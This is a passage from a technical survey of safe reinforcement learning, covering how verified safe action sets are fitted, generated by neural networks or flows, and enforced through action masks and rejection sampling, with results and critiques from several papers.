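*Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* shows how to include such a choice in the optimization. Each polytope that could contain the inner set gets a binary variable, and exactly one of these variables must be 1. The encoding is exact for polytopes given by inequalities. But the binary variables turn the problem into a mixed-integer program, which can take much longer to solve. Each additional obstacle also still multiplies the number of combinations.

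Stolz and colleagues suggest approximating non-convex sets by a union of boxes. The approximation can be as accurate as desired, but the complexity grows exponentially with the number of action components. They leave testing it to future work.

### A tight shape or a fast one

Every P that satisfies the constraints contains only verified actions, so the safety guarantee holds even if P is not the largest possible shape. The program can therefore stop the solver early and use the best valid shape found so far. It should also shrink that shape slightly, because solvers satisfy constraints only up to a small numerical error. A smaller shape gives the learner a smaller range of actions to choose from.

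It is not clear how many safe actions the fit excludes in realistic tasks. The fitted shapes in *Excluding the Irrelevant* covered on average 70% of all actions in the obstacle task, 28% for the two-dimensional quadrotor and 25% for the three-dimensional one. These are shares of all actions, not of the safe ones. If 30% of the two-dimensional quadrotor's actions were safe, the fitted shape would cover nearly all of them, but if 60% were safe, it would miss more than half.

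Computing the sets caused most of the extra training time in these tasks. Reusing a fit in nearby states could save time. The formulas allow this because they accept a small zonotope of starting states instead of a single state. When the starting set contains all robot positions within 0.05 of (5, 4.5) in each coordinate, the limit on a1 + a2 falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The largest box then extends from −1 to 0.1 in both a1 and a2, and covers 47% of the original pentagon instead of 52%. The paper does not test how often a learner would return to the same neighbourhood.

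No fit is needed when the exact inequalities are available. Stolz and colleagues still fit a box inside the polytope for some of their learners, because boxes make the probability calculations in training much simpler. They again maximize a geometric mean, here of the box's side lengths, by solving a second-order cone program, another standard convex form.

Walter and colleagues use the fitted shape only to find a central safe action. Their safeguard moves each proposed action towards this centre by an amount that depends on the distance to the edge of the verified action set, so the learner can still reach actions outside the fitted shape. They compared the fit with a way of finding a centre that needs less computation. This method finds the safe action nearest to the proposed one, continues in the same direction to the opposite edge and takes the midpoint.

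The fit led to better policies in two of three tasks. With the fit, the average total reward was −251 rather than −432 on a quadrotor, and −8,793 rather than −79,594 on a household energy system. On a pendulum, the two methods did equally well. The method that needs less computation changed only unsafe actions, while the fit also changed safe ones, which gave a smoother mapping. Walter and colleagues credit this smoothness for the better results, so the comparison does not show that a more accurate centre helps.

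The safeguard that uses the fit also made training on the pendulum 7.5 to 9.9 times slower than unprotected training. Projection, which needs no fit, made it 4.5 to 5.1 times slower. Walter and colleagues used general-purpose modelling software and expect custom solvers to reduce the overhead.

### Shrinking the disturbance instead

A smaller disturbance set makes more actions safe, whereas a better shape recovers safe actions that the fit missed. If the pushes on the robot at (5, 4.5) were at most 0.05 instead of 0.1, the limit on a1 + a2 would rise from 0.3 to 0.4, and the largest box would grow by 9%. The triangle would remain a valid safe region, since an action that keeps the robot inside it under every push up to 0.1 also does so under every push up to 0.05.

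Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, tried this on a real drone. The small quadrotor flew through a narrowing artificial canyon, where air reflected from the walls disturbed it more and more. During the flight, a regression model predicted the mean and standard deviation of the coming disturbances from recent states, actions and disturbances. The safety test used the predicted mean plus or minus three standard deviations instead of fixed worst-case bounds.

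The program tested each action the learner proposed, using zonotopes for the reachable sets, rather than fitting a shape to the safe actions. It replaced rejected actions with those of a conventional controller. The learner skipped its update whenever this happened, so a cautious test also reduced training. Over five flights with each method, the test accepted 63.1% of actions in the canyon with the learned bounds and 24.99% with the worst-case bounds. These figures are averages over small squares of floor area, so a square the drone crossed quickly counts as much as one where it hovered. Hadjiloizou and colleagues did not measure whether the additional training produced a better policy.

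The learned bounds also weaken the guarantee. Even with normally distributed disturbances and perfect predictions, about 0.27% of values would fall outside three standard deviations. The drone's controller ran at 50 steps per second, so if the disturbances were independent from step to step, each component would exceed its bounds about once every 7 seconds. Each such event would break the assumption behind the safety proof, though not every one would cause a crash.

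## Neural networks trained to generate the safe actions

Theile and colleagues do most of the computation once, before the learner starts training, instead of fitting a shape in each state. They train a neural network that takes a state s and a random vector z and outputs an action. In a given state, different vectors should produce different safe actions, so that varying z covers the whole safe set. This network is called a generator, which is unrelated to the generator vectors of a zonotope.

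The network generates actions, the program runs the safety test on them, and training adjusts the network according to the results. Nobody has to collect examples of safe actions or move the real system.

Write Gen(s, z) for the output and Z for the box that contains the random vectors. A perfect generator would satisfy

{ Gen(s, z) : z ∈ Z } = Verified(s)

in every state. Every output would pass the test, and every verified action would be the output for some z. The right-hand side is Verified(s) and not Safe(s) because the network learns about safety only from the test.

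### Learning from yes/no answers

Theile and colleagues train for a slightly stronger property. If z is uniformly distributed over Z, the actions should be uniformly distributed over the verified action set. The target density is therefore

p(a | s) = φ(s, a) / V(s)

where V(s) is the volume of the verified action set. For the robot at (5, 4.5), the pentagon has an area of 2.555, so the target density is 0.39 inside it and 0 outside.

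Neural networks learn by following gradients, but φ jumps from 1 to 0 at the edge of the set and is flat everywhere else, so its own gradient is useless. The generator's density q also has no simple formula. The method estimates q from samples, and gets its gradient from that estimate. For each state in a training step, the program does the following:

1. Draw 128 or 256 random vectors and compute the generator's action for each.
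2. Estimate q by placing a small bell-shaped bump on every action and averaging the bumps.
3. Add random noise to the actions and run the safety test on the resulting points.
4. Estimate V(s) from the points that pass, giving more weight to those in sparsely sampled areas.
5. Change the network's weights to bring q closer to p.

The last step needs a measure of the difference between two distributions. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which worked best, the gradient is approximately

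(1/2M) Σ (q/q′) log(2q / (p + q)) ∇log q

The sum runs over the M test points, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. The factor q/q′, where q′ is the density from which the test points were drawn, corrects for the noise.

The sign of the logarithm determines whether the generator should produce more or fewer actions near a point. If q is 0.1 at one of the robot's safe actions, the logarithm is log(0.2/0.49), or about −0.9, and the update raises q there. At an unsafe action, p is 0, so the logarithm is log 2, or about 0.7, and the update lowers q. Since φ only affects the value of p, the program never has to differentiate φ.

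A first version without noise did not converge, probably because it tested only actions that the generator already produced. With noise, the program can also find safe actions nearby. But the results depend strongly on the width of the bumps, which the engineer has to choose.

### Separate pieces and the gaps between them

The choice of divergence affects how well the generator covers disconnected sets. Theile and colleagues compared three divergences on sets made of three random circles or rings. The reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence strongly repels the generator from unsafe actions. With it, the generator often covered only one piece of the set. The forward version only attracts the generator to safe actions. With it, the generator covered the pieces well but placed more actions in the gaps between them. The Jensen–Shannon divergence combines both effects and gave the best compromise.

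Training cannot remove the gaps completely. For the car approaching the parked van, a perfect generator that takes a random number z between −1 and 1 could output a shift of −1.1 + 0.9z metres for negative z and 1.1 + 0.9z metres otherwise. This formula jumps at z = 0, but an ordinary neural network's output changes continuously. If the network can steer both left and right of the van, some values of z must produce a shift that hits the van. Training can only make the transition between the two sides steep. If the transition spans z = −0.01 to 0.01, about 1% of random inputs produce a collision.

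This also happened in a path-planning test. The generator took a 31 × 31 image of obstacles and output four numbers that described a curved path. A path was feasible if it avoided the obstacles, had a length within fixed limits and did not bend too sharply. After four hours of training on random maps, the generator produced 256 paths on each of three new maps. On two of them, 254 paths were feasible, and the two failures seemed to lie between separate groups of feasible paths. The third map had four small groups of feasible paths with large gaps between them, and more paths failed.

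### Robotic grasping

In the second application, a simulated gripper had to pick up an object seen in a 128 × 128 image. Each action was two position coordinates and an angle. Because testing many grasps of the same object may be impossible on a real robot, Theile and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the test and used its outputs to train the generator. The second network adds another source of error.

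Three generators were trained per method, with a million grasps each, on four kinds of object. They were then tested on these objects and on a box that had not appeared in training. For the H-shaped object, the good grasps form five separate groups, so an even spread would put almost 20% of the actions in each.

| Training method | Successful grasps, all shapes | Actions in the least-used group, H shape |
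|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | 89.5% | 9.7% |
| Forward Kullback–Leibler | 85.0% | 9.3% |
| Reverse Kullback–Leibler | 82.3% | 5.6% |
| Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning | 85.6% | 0.0% |
| Generative adversarial network | 66.0% | 1.7% |

The maximum-entropy method had a high success rate, but nearly all its grasps came from one group, so a generator can succeed often without covering the set of safe actions. The Jensen–Shannon generator's success rate fell to 70.4% on the unfamiliar box, so a generator that is reliable in the states it was trained on can be much less safe in others.

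### Letting the policy choose the random vector

A generator given random values of z produces safe actions, but these aren't chosen to accomplish a task. In *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024) let the policy choose z. The policy outputs a normal distribution, the program samples a value from it and squashes it into the box Z, and the fixed generator turns the result into an action.

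The learning algorithm records z instead of the action. Every point of the box Z is allowed, so the algorithm can use its standard formulas. A single bell curve over Z can also produce actions in several separate pieces of the safe set. In one experiment, the policy proposed paths from two separate groups early in training, but usually from only one by the end.

The first experiment used a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to reach a target pose among up to 20 spherical obstacles. The model leaves out inertia, so the arm can stop instantly and standing still is always safe. Action mapping learned much faster than an unprotected learner. Its final performance was slightly better than that of action projection, and it had fewer violations. Replacing rejected outputs with "no movement" gave the best performance and no violations.

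In the second experiment, an aircraft that could not slow down or turn sharply had to collect ten targets among obstacles. Each action was a curved path described by five numbers. The test was approximate because it checked only 64 points on each path and looked about two steps ahead. Action mapping clearly outperformed projection. Projection places corrected actions on the edge of the feasible set, where an approximate test is least reliable, so the researchers had to add safety margins for it. With only four test points per path, action mapping was barely better than unprotected learning, while increasing the number beyond 32 made little difference.

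| | Unprotected | Projection | Action mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: training | 11.6 h | 23.5 h | 16.8 h |
| Arm: one decision | 0.87 ms | 6.70 ms | 1.45 ms |
| Aircraft: training | 13.0 h | 22.0 h | 16.3 h |
| Aircraft: one decision | 1.33 ms | 8.06 ms | 2.28 ms |

The training times for action mapping include 5.5 hours for the arm's generator and 3.3 hours for the aircraft's. Engineers can reuse a generator for other tasks with the same safety rules, since it contains no information about the reward.

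The method requires a very fast test. With the published settings, the arm's generator trained for a million steps, with 16 states per step and 1,024 tests per state, for a total of about 16 billion tests. A graphics processor could run these in parallel. The exact zonotope containment search in five dimensions takes 0.47 seconds on average, so 16 billion of these searches would take more than 240 years if run one after another.

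### Unsafe outputs and missing actions

A trained generator can err by outputting an unsafe action or by missing a safe one, meaning that no value of z produces it.

Even rare unsafe outputs break the safety guarantee. If 2 of every 256 actions are unsafe, as on the better path-planning maps, a learner that draws its actions independently will take about eight unsafe actions in 1,000 steps. Its chance of taking none is about 0.04%. Theile and colleagues acknowledge that action mapping gives no strict safety guarantee. So does *Continuous World Coverage Path Planning for Fixed-Wing UAVs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies action mapping to drones.

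The program can restore the guarantee by testing each output again and using a backup action if the test fails. The earlier proof by induction then applies, provided a verified backup always exists. Ensuring this is easy for an arm that can stand still but much harder for an aircraft, which cannot stop.

If the generator misses some safe actions, the learner can still stay safe by choosing others, but it may not find the best policy. The bumps used in training tend to keep the generator away from the edge of the set, where the best action often is. For the robot travelling towards (10, 0), for example, the most useful action, (1, −0.7), is a corner of the pentagon.

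Missing actions are also harder to detect than unsafe outputs, because the test only checks actions that the generator produces. Reducing one error can increase the other. When the grasping program discarded the 10% of actions that the imitation network rated lowest, the Jensen–Shannon generator's success rate rose from 89.5% to 91.6%, but the share of actions in the least-used group for the H shape fell from 9.7% to 9.2%.

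### Normalizing flows

*FlowPG* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2024) uses a normalizing flow, a generator built from reversible steps. Each step copies some components of its input vector, then shifts and scales the others by amounts that depend on the copied components and the state. Because the copied components don't change, the program can recompute these amounts and undo the step.

Because the flow is reversible, its density is easy to calculate without bumps. If a step stretches a small area to twice its size, the density there halves. Reversibility also lets the program measure missing actions, by running the flow backwards from a known valid action and checking whether the resulting vector lies in the box Z.

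FlowPG learns from examples of valid actions, which can be hard to find. In a task with a two-jointed arm, the actions must satisfy a1² + a2² ≤ 0.05, and only 3.93% of random actions do. FlowPG therefore collects examples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle that moves inside the valid set and bounces off its edges. Collecting a million examples took up to five minutes.

| Task | Valid outputs | Valid actions the flow can produce |
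|---|---|---|
| Two-jointed arm | 99.98% | 97.85% |
| Half-cheetah (running robot) | 97.25% | 78.01% |
| Hopping robot | 87.89% | 81.61% |
| Walking robot | 86.58% | 83.58% |
| Bike sharing | 85.56% | 82.35% |

FlowPG projects invalid outputs onto the valid set. It trained two to three times faster than the best previous method, which solves an optimization problem for each policy update.

The successor, by Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025), in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, needs no examples. It minimizes the average of

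1000 × (size of the violation) − log(stretching factor)

The first term penalizes invalid outputs, and the second rewards the flow for spreading out its outputs. The penalty requires a test that measures how badly an action fails, not just whether it fails. For the robot, the program can compute this measure by adding up the amounts by which the inequalities exceed their limits.

During training on the half-cheetah, 5.04% of the successor's actions were invalid before projection, compared with 61.10% of FlowPG's. On a non-convex task with the two-jointed arm, the figures were 0.01% for the successor and 24.79% for FlowPG. FlowPG did better on the simple disc, with 0.03% compared with the successor's 1.70%.

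The figure of 61.10% is surprising because FlowPG's flow had given valid outputs for 97.25% of random inputs on a half-cheetah task. The setups may have differed, but results on random inputs are also a poor guide to how the flow performs during reinforcement learning. The policy learns to choose the inputs that earn the most reward, and those may be the ones on which the flow fails. The robot can also reach states that were rare in the flow's training data.

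A flow is a reversible continuous map, so it cannot turn a box into a ring or into separate pieces. If the safe set has such a shape, the flow must either miss safe actions or include unsafe ones. The 2025 method also minimizes the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, and this divergence made Theile and colleagues' generators concentrate on one piece of the safe set.

For constraints on the next state, Brahmanage and colleagues used the learned linear model of Dalal and colleagues, which is only approximate. In two spaceship tasks, 12.06% and 10.78% of training episodes still ended in a constraint violation after projection.

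### Recovering the guarantee

One way to recover a proof is to replace the learned generator with a formula. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies* (2024) constructs the steps of a flow directly from the constraints. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping*, Richter, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) generalize the gauge map to work between any two bounded convex sets with non-empty interiors. They prove that different inputs give different allowed outputs and that every allowed output is reachable, so neither kind of error can occur.

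They also reduce the gauge map's distortion. In the robot example, the gauge map sends a quarter of uniformly drawn inputs to the small triangle, and their correction for two dimensions would reduce that share to less than 2%. In higher dimensions, they use an approximate correction. In simulated robot table tennis, the method learned faster and performed better than earlier combinations of reinforcement learning and optimal control.

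The proof covers only convex sets and the current step. Richter and colleagues note that safety at later steps requires something more, such as a control-invariant terminal set.

*Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the learned generator but runs the yes/no test inside it. The network builds an action in several small moves, starting from a point that has passed the test. If a move would leave the feasible set, the program searches along it for a point near the edge that still passes, and ends the move there. The final action has therefore always passed the test. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) shortens moves in a similar way but needs an explicit description of the constraints.

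During training, the program also tests pairs of points on opposite sides of a spot near the edge. Pairs whose two points get different answers show roughly which way the edge faces, which gives the network a gradient.

Ma and colleagues trained their policy on 150 demonstrations of a simulated arm moving a bottle past an obstacle. With the safeguard, all steps were safe, compared with 78.25% without it. The policy completed the task in 11 of 30 attempts with the safeguard and 13 of 30 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The safeguard also increased the time needed to generate a sequence of 20 arm positions from 0.071 to 1.345 seconds. Their test checked individual arm positions for collisions, so it did not prove that the arm could remain safe afterwards. Using φ instead would prove this.

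The search normally stops where a move first leaves the feasible set, so the output stays in the piece of that set where the search started. If the car's generator starts with a shift to the left of the van, it cannot reach a shift to the right. To generate both, the program would need a safe starting point on each side.

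## Drawing actions from the set during training, and the time it takes

The policy has to choose from the set of safe actions for the current state, but a policy for continuous actions usually outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, which gives every action some probability, including the unsafe ones. *Excluding the Irrelevant* develops three masks that confine the policy to the set. The ray mask moves each sampled action towards the set's centre. The generator mask lets the policy choose the coefficients of a zonotope, and the distributional mask cuts off the part of the distribution that lies outside the set.

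A mask can also affect the learning update. Policy-gradient algorithms change the network's weights in the direction

average of ∇log π(a | s) · Adv(s, a)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Adv, the advantage, estimates how much more reward the action earned than the policy's average action in that state. The formula assumes that the program drew the action from the density π(a | s). A mask changes that density, so the update may need to change too.

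### The ray mask

Draw a line from the centre c of the safe set through the sampled action a. Let λ_safe be the distance from c to the edge of the safe set along this line, and λ_all the distance to the edge of the set of all actions. The mask replaces a with

a′ = c + (λ_safe / λ_all)(a − c)

For the robot at (5, 4.5), c can be the centre of the largest box, (−0.425, −0.425). From c towards (1, 1), each component can grow by 0.575 before the action reaches the slanted edge of the pentagon, and by 1.425 before it reaches the limit of the robot's strength. The ratio is about 0.40, so the mask moves (1, 1) to (0.15, 0.15), on the edge of the pentagon. The mask scales the distance from c of every action in that direction by the same ratio, so it also moves (0, 0), which was already safe, to about (−0.25, −0.25).

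The policy can still reach every safe action. The move (1, −0.7), which the largest box leaves out, lies on the edge of both sets, so the mask leaves it unchanged. The mask needs only a centre and the distance to the edge, so it can use the whole pentagon.

The learning update needs no correction, because the mask multiplies the density of each action by a factor that depends on the two sets but not on the network's weights. In the logarithm, this factor becomes a separate term with zero gradient, so ∇log π′(a′ | s) = ∇log π(a | s). The program can therefore run an ordinary learning algorithm and treat the mask as part of the robot's environment.

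Walter and colleagues' method learns by differentiating through the simulator, so moving safe actions weakens the gradient. The mask multiplies the gradient along the line by the ratio, which is 0.40 for the robot. Walter and colleagues propose a variant that uses the hyperbolic tangent to move safe actions less. It would send (0, 0) to about (−0.06, −0.06) and still send (1, 1) to (0.15, 0.15).

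Changing actions more often does not necessarily make a policy worse at its task. In *X-Safe*, Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) put a ray mask on a trained policy for a simulated robot arm that picks a can out of a cluttered bin. The mask changed the action in 54.2% of steps, partly because it slows the arm near obstacles. RAIL, an earlier safeguard that intervenes only when the proposed actions would lead to a collision, changed the action in 22.5% of steps. But the success rate fell from 73.3% to 66.4% with the ray mask and to 53.2% with RAIL. The two safeguards also model the arm differently, so the mask may not explain the whole gap. The sets in this experiment were only probably safe, because the program built them by checking random arm positions for collisions.

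### The generator mask

If the safe set is a zonotope c + Gβ, the policy can output β directly, as one number between −1 and 1 for each generator. The robot's largest box has the generators (0.575, 0) and (0, 0.575), so β = (0, 0) gives the centre and β = (1, 1) gives (0.15, 0.15). The number of generators must be the same in every state, because the network has a fixed number of outputs. The policy can reach only the actions in the zonotope, which contains at most 69% of the safe actions in the robot's pentagon.

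If β has a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, the action has a normal distribution with mean c + Gμ and covariance GΣGᵀ. The gradient of its log-density with respect to μ is

Gᵀ(GΣGᵀ)⁻¹(a − c − Gμ)

This differs from the ordinary gradient when there are more generators than action components, because several values of β then give the same action. Suppose a = β1 + β2, and both entries of β have variance 1. If β1 is 0.5 above its mean and β2 is 0.5 below, the action is the same as at the mean, and the formula gives zero. The ordinary gradient would push β1 up and β2 down, although together these changes don't affect the action. When G is square and invertible, the two gradients give the same update.

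A normal distribution sometimes produces values of β outside the range from −1 to 1, for which c + Gβ may be unsafe, so the program has to clip them first. The ray mask likewise needs an action within the robot's limits. The density formulas for both masks ignore the clipping.

For boxes, the generator mask is equivalent to an earlier method that rescales each action component separately. The ray mask is not always equivalent to that method, although *Excluding the Irrelevant* states that both masks are. For example, rescaling sends (0, 0), the midpoint of all the robot's actions, to the centre of the box at (−0.425, −0.425), while the ray mask sends it to (−0.25, −0.25).

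### The distributional mask

The distributional mask is the continuous version of the mask for a finite action list:

π′(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Z(s)

The normalizing constant Z(s) is the integral of π(a | s) over the safe set, which equals the probability that the unmasked policy would draw a safe action. This mask leaves safe actions unchanged and keeps their relative probabilities the same.

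In general, there is no simple formula for drawing from this distribution, so the program uses a random walk called hit-and-run:

1. Start at a safe action.
2. Choose a random direction.
3. Find where the line in that direction leaves the safe set on either side.
4. Draw a new action from the part of the line inside the set, following the policy's density along it.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The horizontal line through (−0.425, −0.425) stays inside the robot's pentagon from a1 = −1 to a1 = 0.725. The walk makes N³ moves for N action components, or 8 moves for two components, 64 for four and 216 for six. Every point it visits is safe, so a walk that is too short distorts the distribution of actions but does not break the safety guarantee.

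The correct gradient for the update is

∇log π′(a | s) = ∇log π(a | s) − ∇log Z(s)

*Excluding the Irrelevant* drops the last term because it is intractable for zonotopes.

### Results on four tasks

The paper tests the masks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. In Seeker, a point robot must reach a goal behind a round obstacle. In the next two tasks, a quadrotor must be stabilized, first in two dimensions and then in three. The fitted sets for these three tasks covered on average 70%, 28% and 25% of all actions. The fourth task, Walker2D, uses the walking robot with the power limit, and only about 8% of its actions stay within that limit.

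The table gives the average total reward per test run after training with ten random seeds. Plain training used PPO without a mask. Replacement swapped each action outside the set for a random one inside it.

| Method | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | −71.03 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1.19 |
| Replacement | −60.21 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 234.93 |
| Ray mask | −20.45 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,941.82 |
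| Generator mask | 18.60 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,443.62 |
| Distributional mask | −13.66 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not run |

Plain training did worst on every task. It learned nothing useful on the 3D quadrotor, and three of its ten runs failed on the 2D quadrotor. The masks clearly beat replacement in Seeker and Walker2D but were about equal to it on the quadrotors. Based on the first three tasks, the paper suggests that masks beat replacement when the safe set is not too small. Walker2D contradicts this, since the masks had their largest advantage there even though its safe set is the smallest.

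The comparison in Walker2D puts plain training at a disadvantage, because an episode ended as soon as an action exceeded the power limit. Without the limit, plain PPO scored 2,177.57, about 12% more than the ray mask, but only 0.05% of its actions in testing would have stayed within the limit. The difference in score is much smaller than the standard deviation within each method, which was about 1,000.

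The generator mask probably did worse than the ray mask in Walker2D because its policy had to output 36 numbers to control six motors. In early experiments with 12 generators, the generator mask did better than the ray mask, even though fewer generators cover less of the permitted set.

Part of the gap in Seeker may come from tuning. The researchers ran 50 tuning trials for each method and task, and the resulting learning rate was 430 times higher for the ray mask than for replacement. The replacement learner also often reached the goal during training but failed in all ten test runs plotted in the paper. The researchers attribute this to testing the policy without its random sampling.

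### Where the training time went

The same experiments give the average length of a training run in hours:

| Method | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.045 | 1.049 | 0.493 | 0.350 |
| Replacement | 0.823 | 2.782 | 1.765 | 0.880 |
| Ray mask | 0.865 | 3.140 | 2.031 | 0.962 |
| Generator mask | 0.699 | 2.533 | 1.528 | 0.557 |
| Distributional mask | 1.620 | 4.083 | 3.130 | about 60 |

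With the generator mask, training took 15.5 times as long as plain training in Seeker, 2.4 times as long on the 2D quadrotor and 3.1 times as long on the 3D one. The factor for Seeker is so large mainly because simulating a point robot takes almost no time.

These runs had to compute a new set in every state. The generator mask itself adds only a small matrix multiplication per action, so nearly all its extra time went into computing the sets. Subtracting its time from that of the other masks gives a rough estimate of what they spent on sampling:

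| Extra hours | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the sets | 0.65 | 1.48 | 1.04 |
| Sampling with the ray mask | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Sampling with the distributional mask | 0.92 | 1.55 | 1.60 |

The learning curves cover 200,000 steps for Seeker and the 2D quadrotor and 50,000 for the 3D quadrotor. Computing a set therefore took about 12 milliseconds per step for Seeker, 27 for the 2D quadrotor and 75 for the 3D quadrotor. These estimates are rough because tuning also gave each method its own batch size and number of passes over the data. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) notes that the mask can be the bottleneck for finite action lists too.

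In Walker2D, the program computed the set only once, so nearly all the extra time went to sampling actions. The generator mask added about 0.2 hours and the ray mask 0.6. The distributional mask would have needed about 60 hours, 170 times as long as plain training, so the researchers left it out. It samples each action with a random walk of 216 moves, and each move requires finding two points on the edge of the set. For a zonotope, finding each point means solving a linear program, so one action requires solving 432 linear programs.

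The ray mask solves one such program per action. If the set is a list of inequalities instead, the mask only computes one ratio per inequality and finds the smallest, which takes almost no time.

The paper's learning curves compare the methods by training steps, not hours. On the 3D quadrotor, plain training could have run three times as many steps in the time the generator mask took. It might have learned more, but it would still have had no safety guarantee.

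### Why the normalizing constant matters

In later work, Stolz and colleagues found that dropping ∇log Z(s) from the update can ruin learning. For example, suppose an action has a single component, the safe actions run from −1 to 0.15, and the policy has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Only about 4.5% of the policy's draws are safe, and the safe ones average about −0.05.

Now suppose the program draws the safe action 0.1, which earns more reward than average. The learner should raise the policy's mean, because 0.1 is higher than the policy's typical safe action. The correct gradient is 0.62, which raises the mean. The shortened formula instead compares 0.1 with the mean itself, which is 1, and gives −3.6, which lowers the mean.

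If the advantages were exact, such errors would cancel on average, because the missing term is the same for every action in a state and exact advantages in a state average to zero. In practice, the advantages are noisy estimates from a few samples, so large errors can remain.

Stolz and colleagues also suggest that the masked policy often draws actions that are very unlikely under the original distribution, and that this can make the gradient too small. In the example, however, the gradient is too large.

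Soft actor-critic (SAC), another common algorithm, has a further problem because it rewards the policy for entropy, a measure of randomness. If the safe set is narrow, widening the original distribution would increase its entropy, and therefore the reward, but hardly change which actions the robot takes.

### Estimating the constant with boxes

If the safe set is a box and the policy draws each component independently, Z is a product of one-dimensional probabilities that the program can look up. The entropy also has an exact formula, and the program can draw actions without a random walk. For other convex sets, Stolz and colleagues estimate Z from the largest box inside the set, the smallest box around it, or a mixture of the two. In d dimensions, the mixture gives the outer box a weight of 1/2^d and the inner box the rest. The program uses the boxes only in the learning update and still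 draws actions from the full safe set, so an inaccurate estimate cannot make an action unsafe.

For the robot at (5, 4.5), suppose the policy has a mean of (0, 0) and a standard deviation of 0.5 in each component. The true value of Z for the pentagon is about 0.62. The inner box gives 0.35, the outer box 0.91, and the mixture 0.49.

The mixture also had the smallest median error in tests on random polytopes in two to six dimensions. But the most accurate estimate did not lead to the best learning. The researchers trained PPO and SAC learners, with ten runs each, on Seeker tasks with several obstacles in two and three dimensions and on the 2D quadrotor:

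| Task | What worked best | Without the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker, 2D | Outer box, with both algorithms | Struggled to learn |
| Seeker, 3D | Outer box with SAC | Failed |
| Quadrotor, PPO | Safe set reduced to a box, exact constant | Failed with box sets, learned with polytopes |
| Quadrotor, SAC | Box set with exact constant, or polytope with inner box | Failed with box sets, stalled with polytopes |

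The box sets give the clearest evidence, because the two learners draw from the same set and differ only in the update. The learner that used the exact constant did well, while the one that left it out failed or struggled. The polytope results are less consistent. On the quadrotor with PPO, leaving out the constant worked slightly better than using any of the estimates.

Stolz and colleagues think the outer box did well because it overestimates Z, which can otherwise be so tiny when the safe set is small that the calculation becomes unstable. For the robot, the outer box is the whole square of possible actions, so this estimate would contain no information about the slanted wall. A good result with it would therefore not come from describing the safe set accurately.

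These failures also contrast with the 2024 results, in which the distributional mask had the best score on the 2D quadrotor even though it left out the constant. Tuning may explain some of the difference. In 2024, the researchers tuned each mask separately, but in the later experiments they tuned the basic algorithms and reused those settings for every version of the mask.

The paper's entropy formula for a safe set made of separate boxes contains an error. It adds up the entropies of the boxes without weighting each by its probability. For example, if the car approaching the parked van can shift by −2 to −1.1 metres or by 1.1 to 2 metres, with all shifts equally likely, the correct entropy is log 1.8, or about 0.59, but the printed formula gives 0.48.

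### Rejection sampling and its missing time limit

The simplest way to draw from the masked distribution is rejection sampling, which means sampling from the unmasked policy until an action passes the safety test. Each attempt succeeds with probability Z, so the program needs 1/Z attempts on average, or about 1.6 when Z = 0.62.

The chance that the first k attempts all fail is (1 − Z)^k, which never reaches zero, so no number of attempts is certain to be enough. If Z is 0.001, all of the first 100 attempts fail about 90% of the time. Z is likely to be this small when the safe set is small, especially if actions have many components. For example, a box that covers half the range of each component contains half of all actions in one dimension but only 1.6% in six.

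Even a large safe set can have a tiny Z if the policy puts almost all its probability outside the set. Suppose the robot has learned to move up and to the right, with a mean of (1, 1) and a standard deviation of 0.1. At (5, 4.5), 64% of its possible actions are safe, but the chance of drawing one of them is about 1 in 10³³, so the program would in effect be stuck.

Stolz and colleagues therefore combine the two ways of sampling. The program makes up to 100 rejection attempts and, if all fail, switches to the random walk, which always ends after a fixed number of moves. In their timings on the random polytopes, the random walk alone was typically the slowest but varied little, while rejection alone was usually fast but sometimes extremely slow. The combination removed the extremely slow cases and, in lower dimensions, also had a shorter median time. If Z is usually small during training, however,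 most actions need the random walk after 100 failed attempts, and training can still be slow.

SAC also requires computing how each action would change if the policy's mean or spread changed. Stolz and colleagues do this by writing the action as a = μ + Lε, where L describes the spread and ε is random noise, restricted so that a is safe. They treat ε as fixed when μ changes, which is an approximation because the allowed range of ε also depends on μ. For example, if a safe action lies on the edge of the set, raising μ in this formula would push it outside.

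The random walk requires a convex set. If the set consists of several convex pieces, the program can first choose a piece according to its probability and then sample inside it. For other shapes, such as the notched set of Kochdumper and colleagues, Stolz and colleagues recommend limiting the number of rejections and using a known safe action once the limit is reached. This bounds the sampling time but selects the known action more often than the masked distribution would.

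### Rejecting actions without computing the set

Rejection sampling needs only the safety test, so the program can draw from the whole verified action set, whatever its shape, without describing it. The method works only if enough of the policy's proposed actions pass the test. In *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*, Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025) train the policy to propose actions that pass.

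Hung and colleagues treat each rejected action as a step that gives the learner a penalty and changes nothing else. The program stores these imaginary steps separately and learns from them along with the real ones. They prove that an optimal policy for the original task is still optimal with the penalties. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, so receiving a penalty is always worse than taking an allowed action.

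Counting rejected proposals as steps also avoids the problem of the normalizing constant, because the algorithm then updates the unmasked policy, whose density is known exactly.

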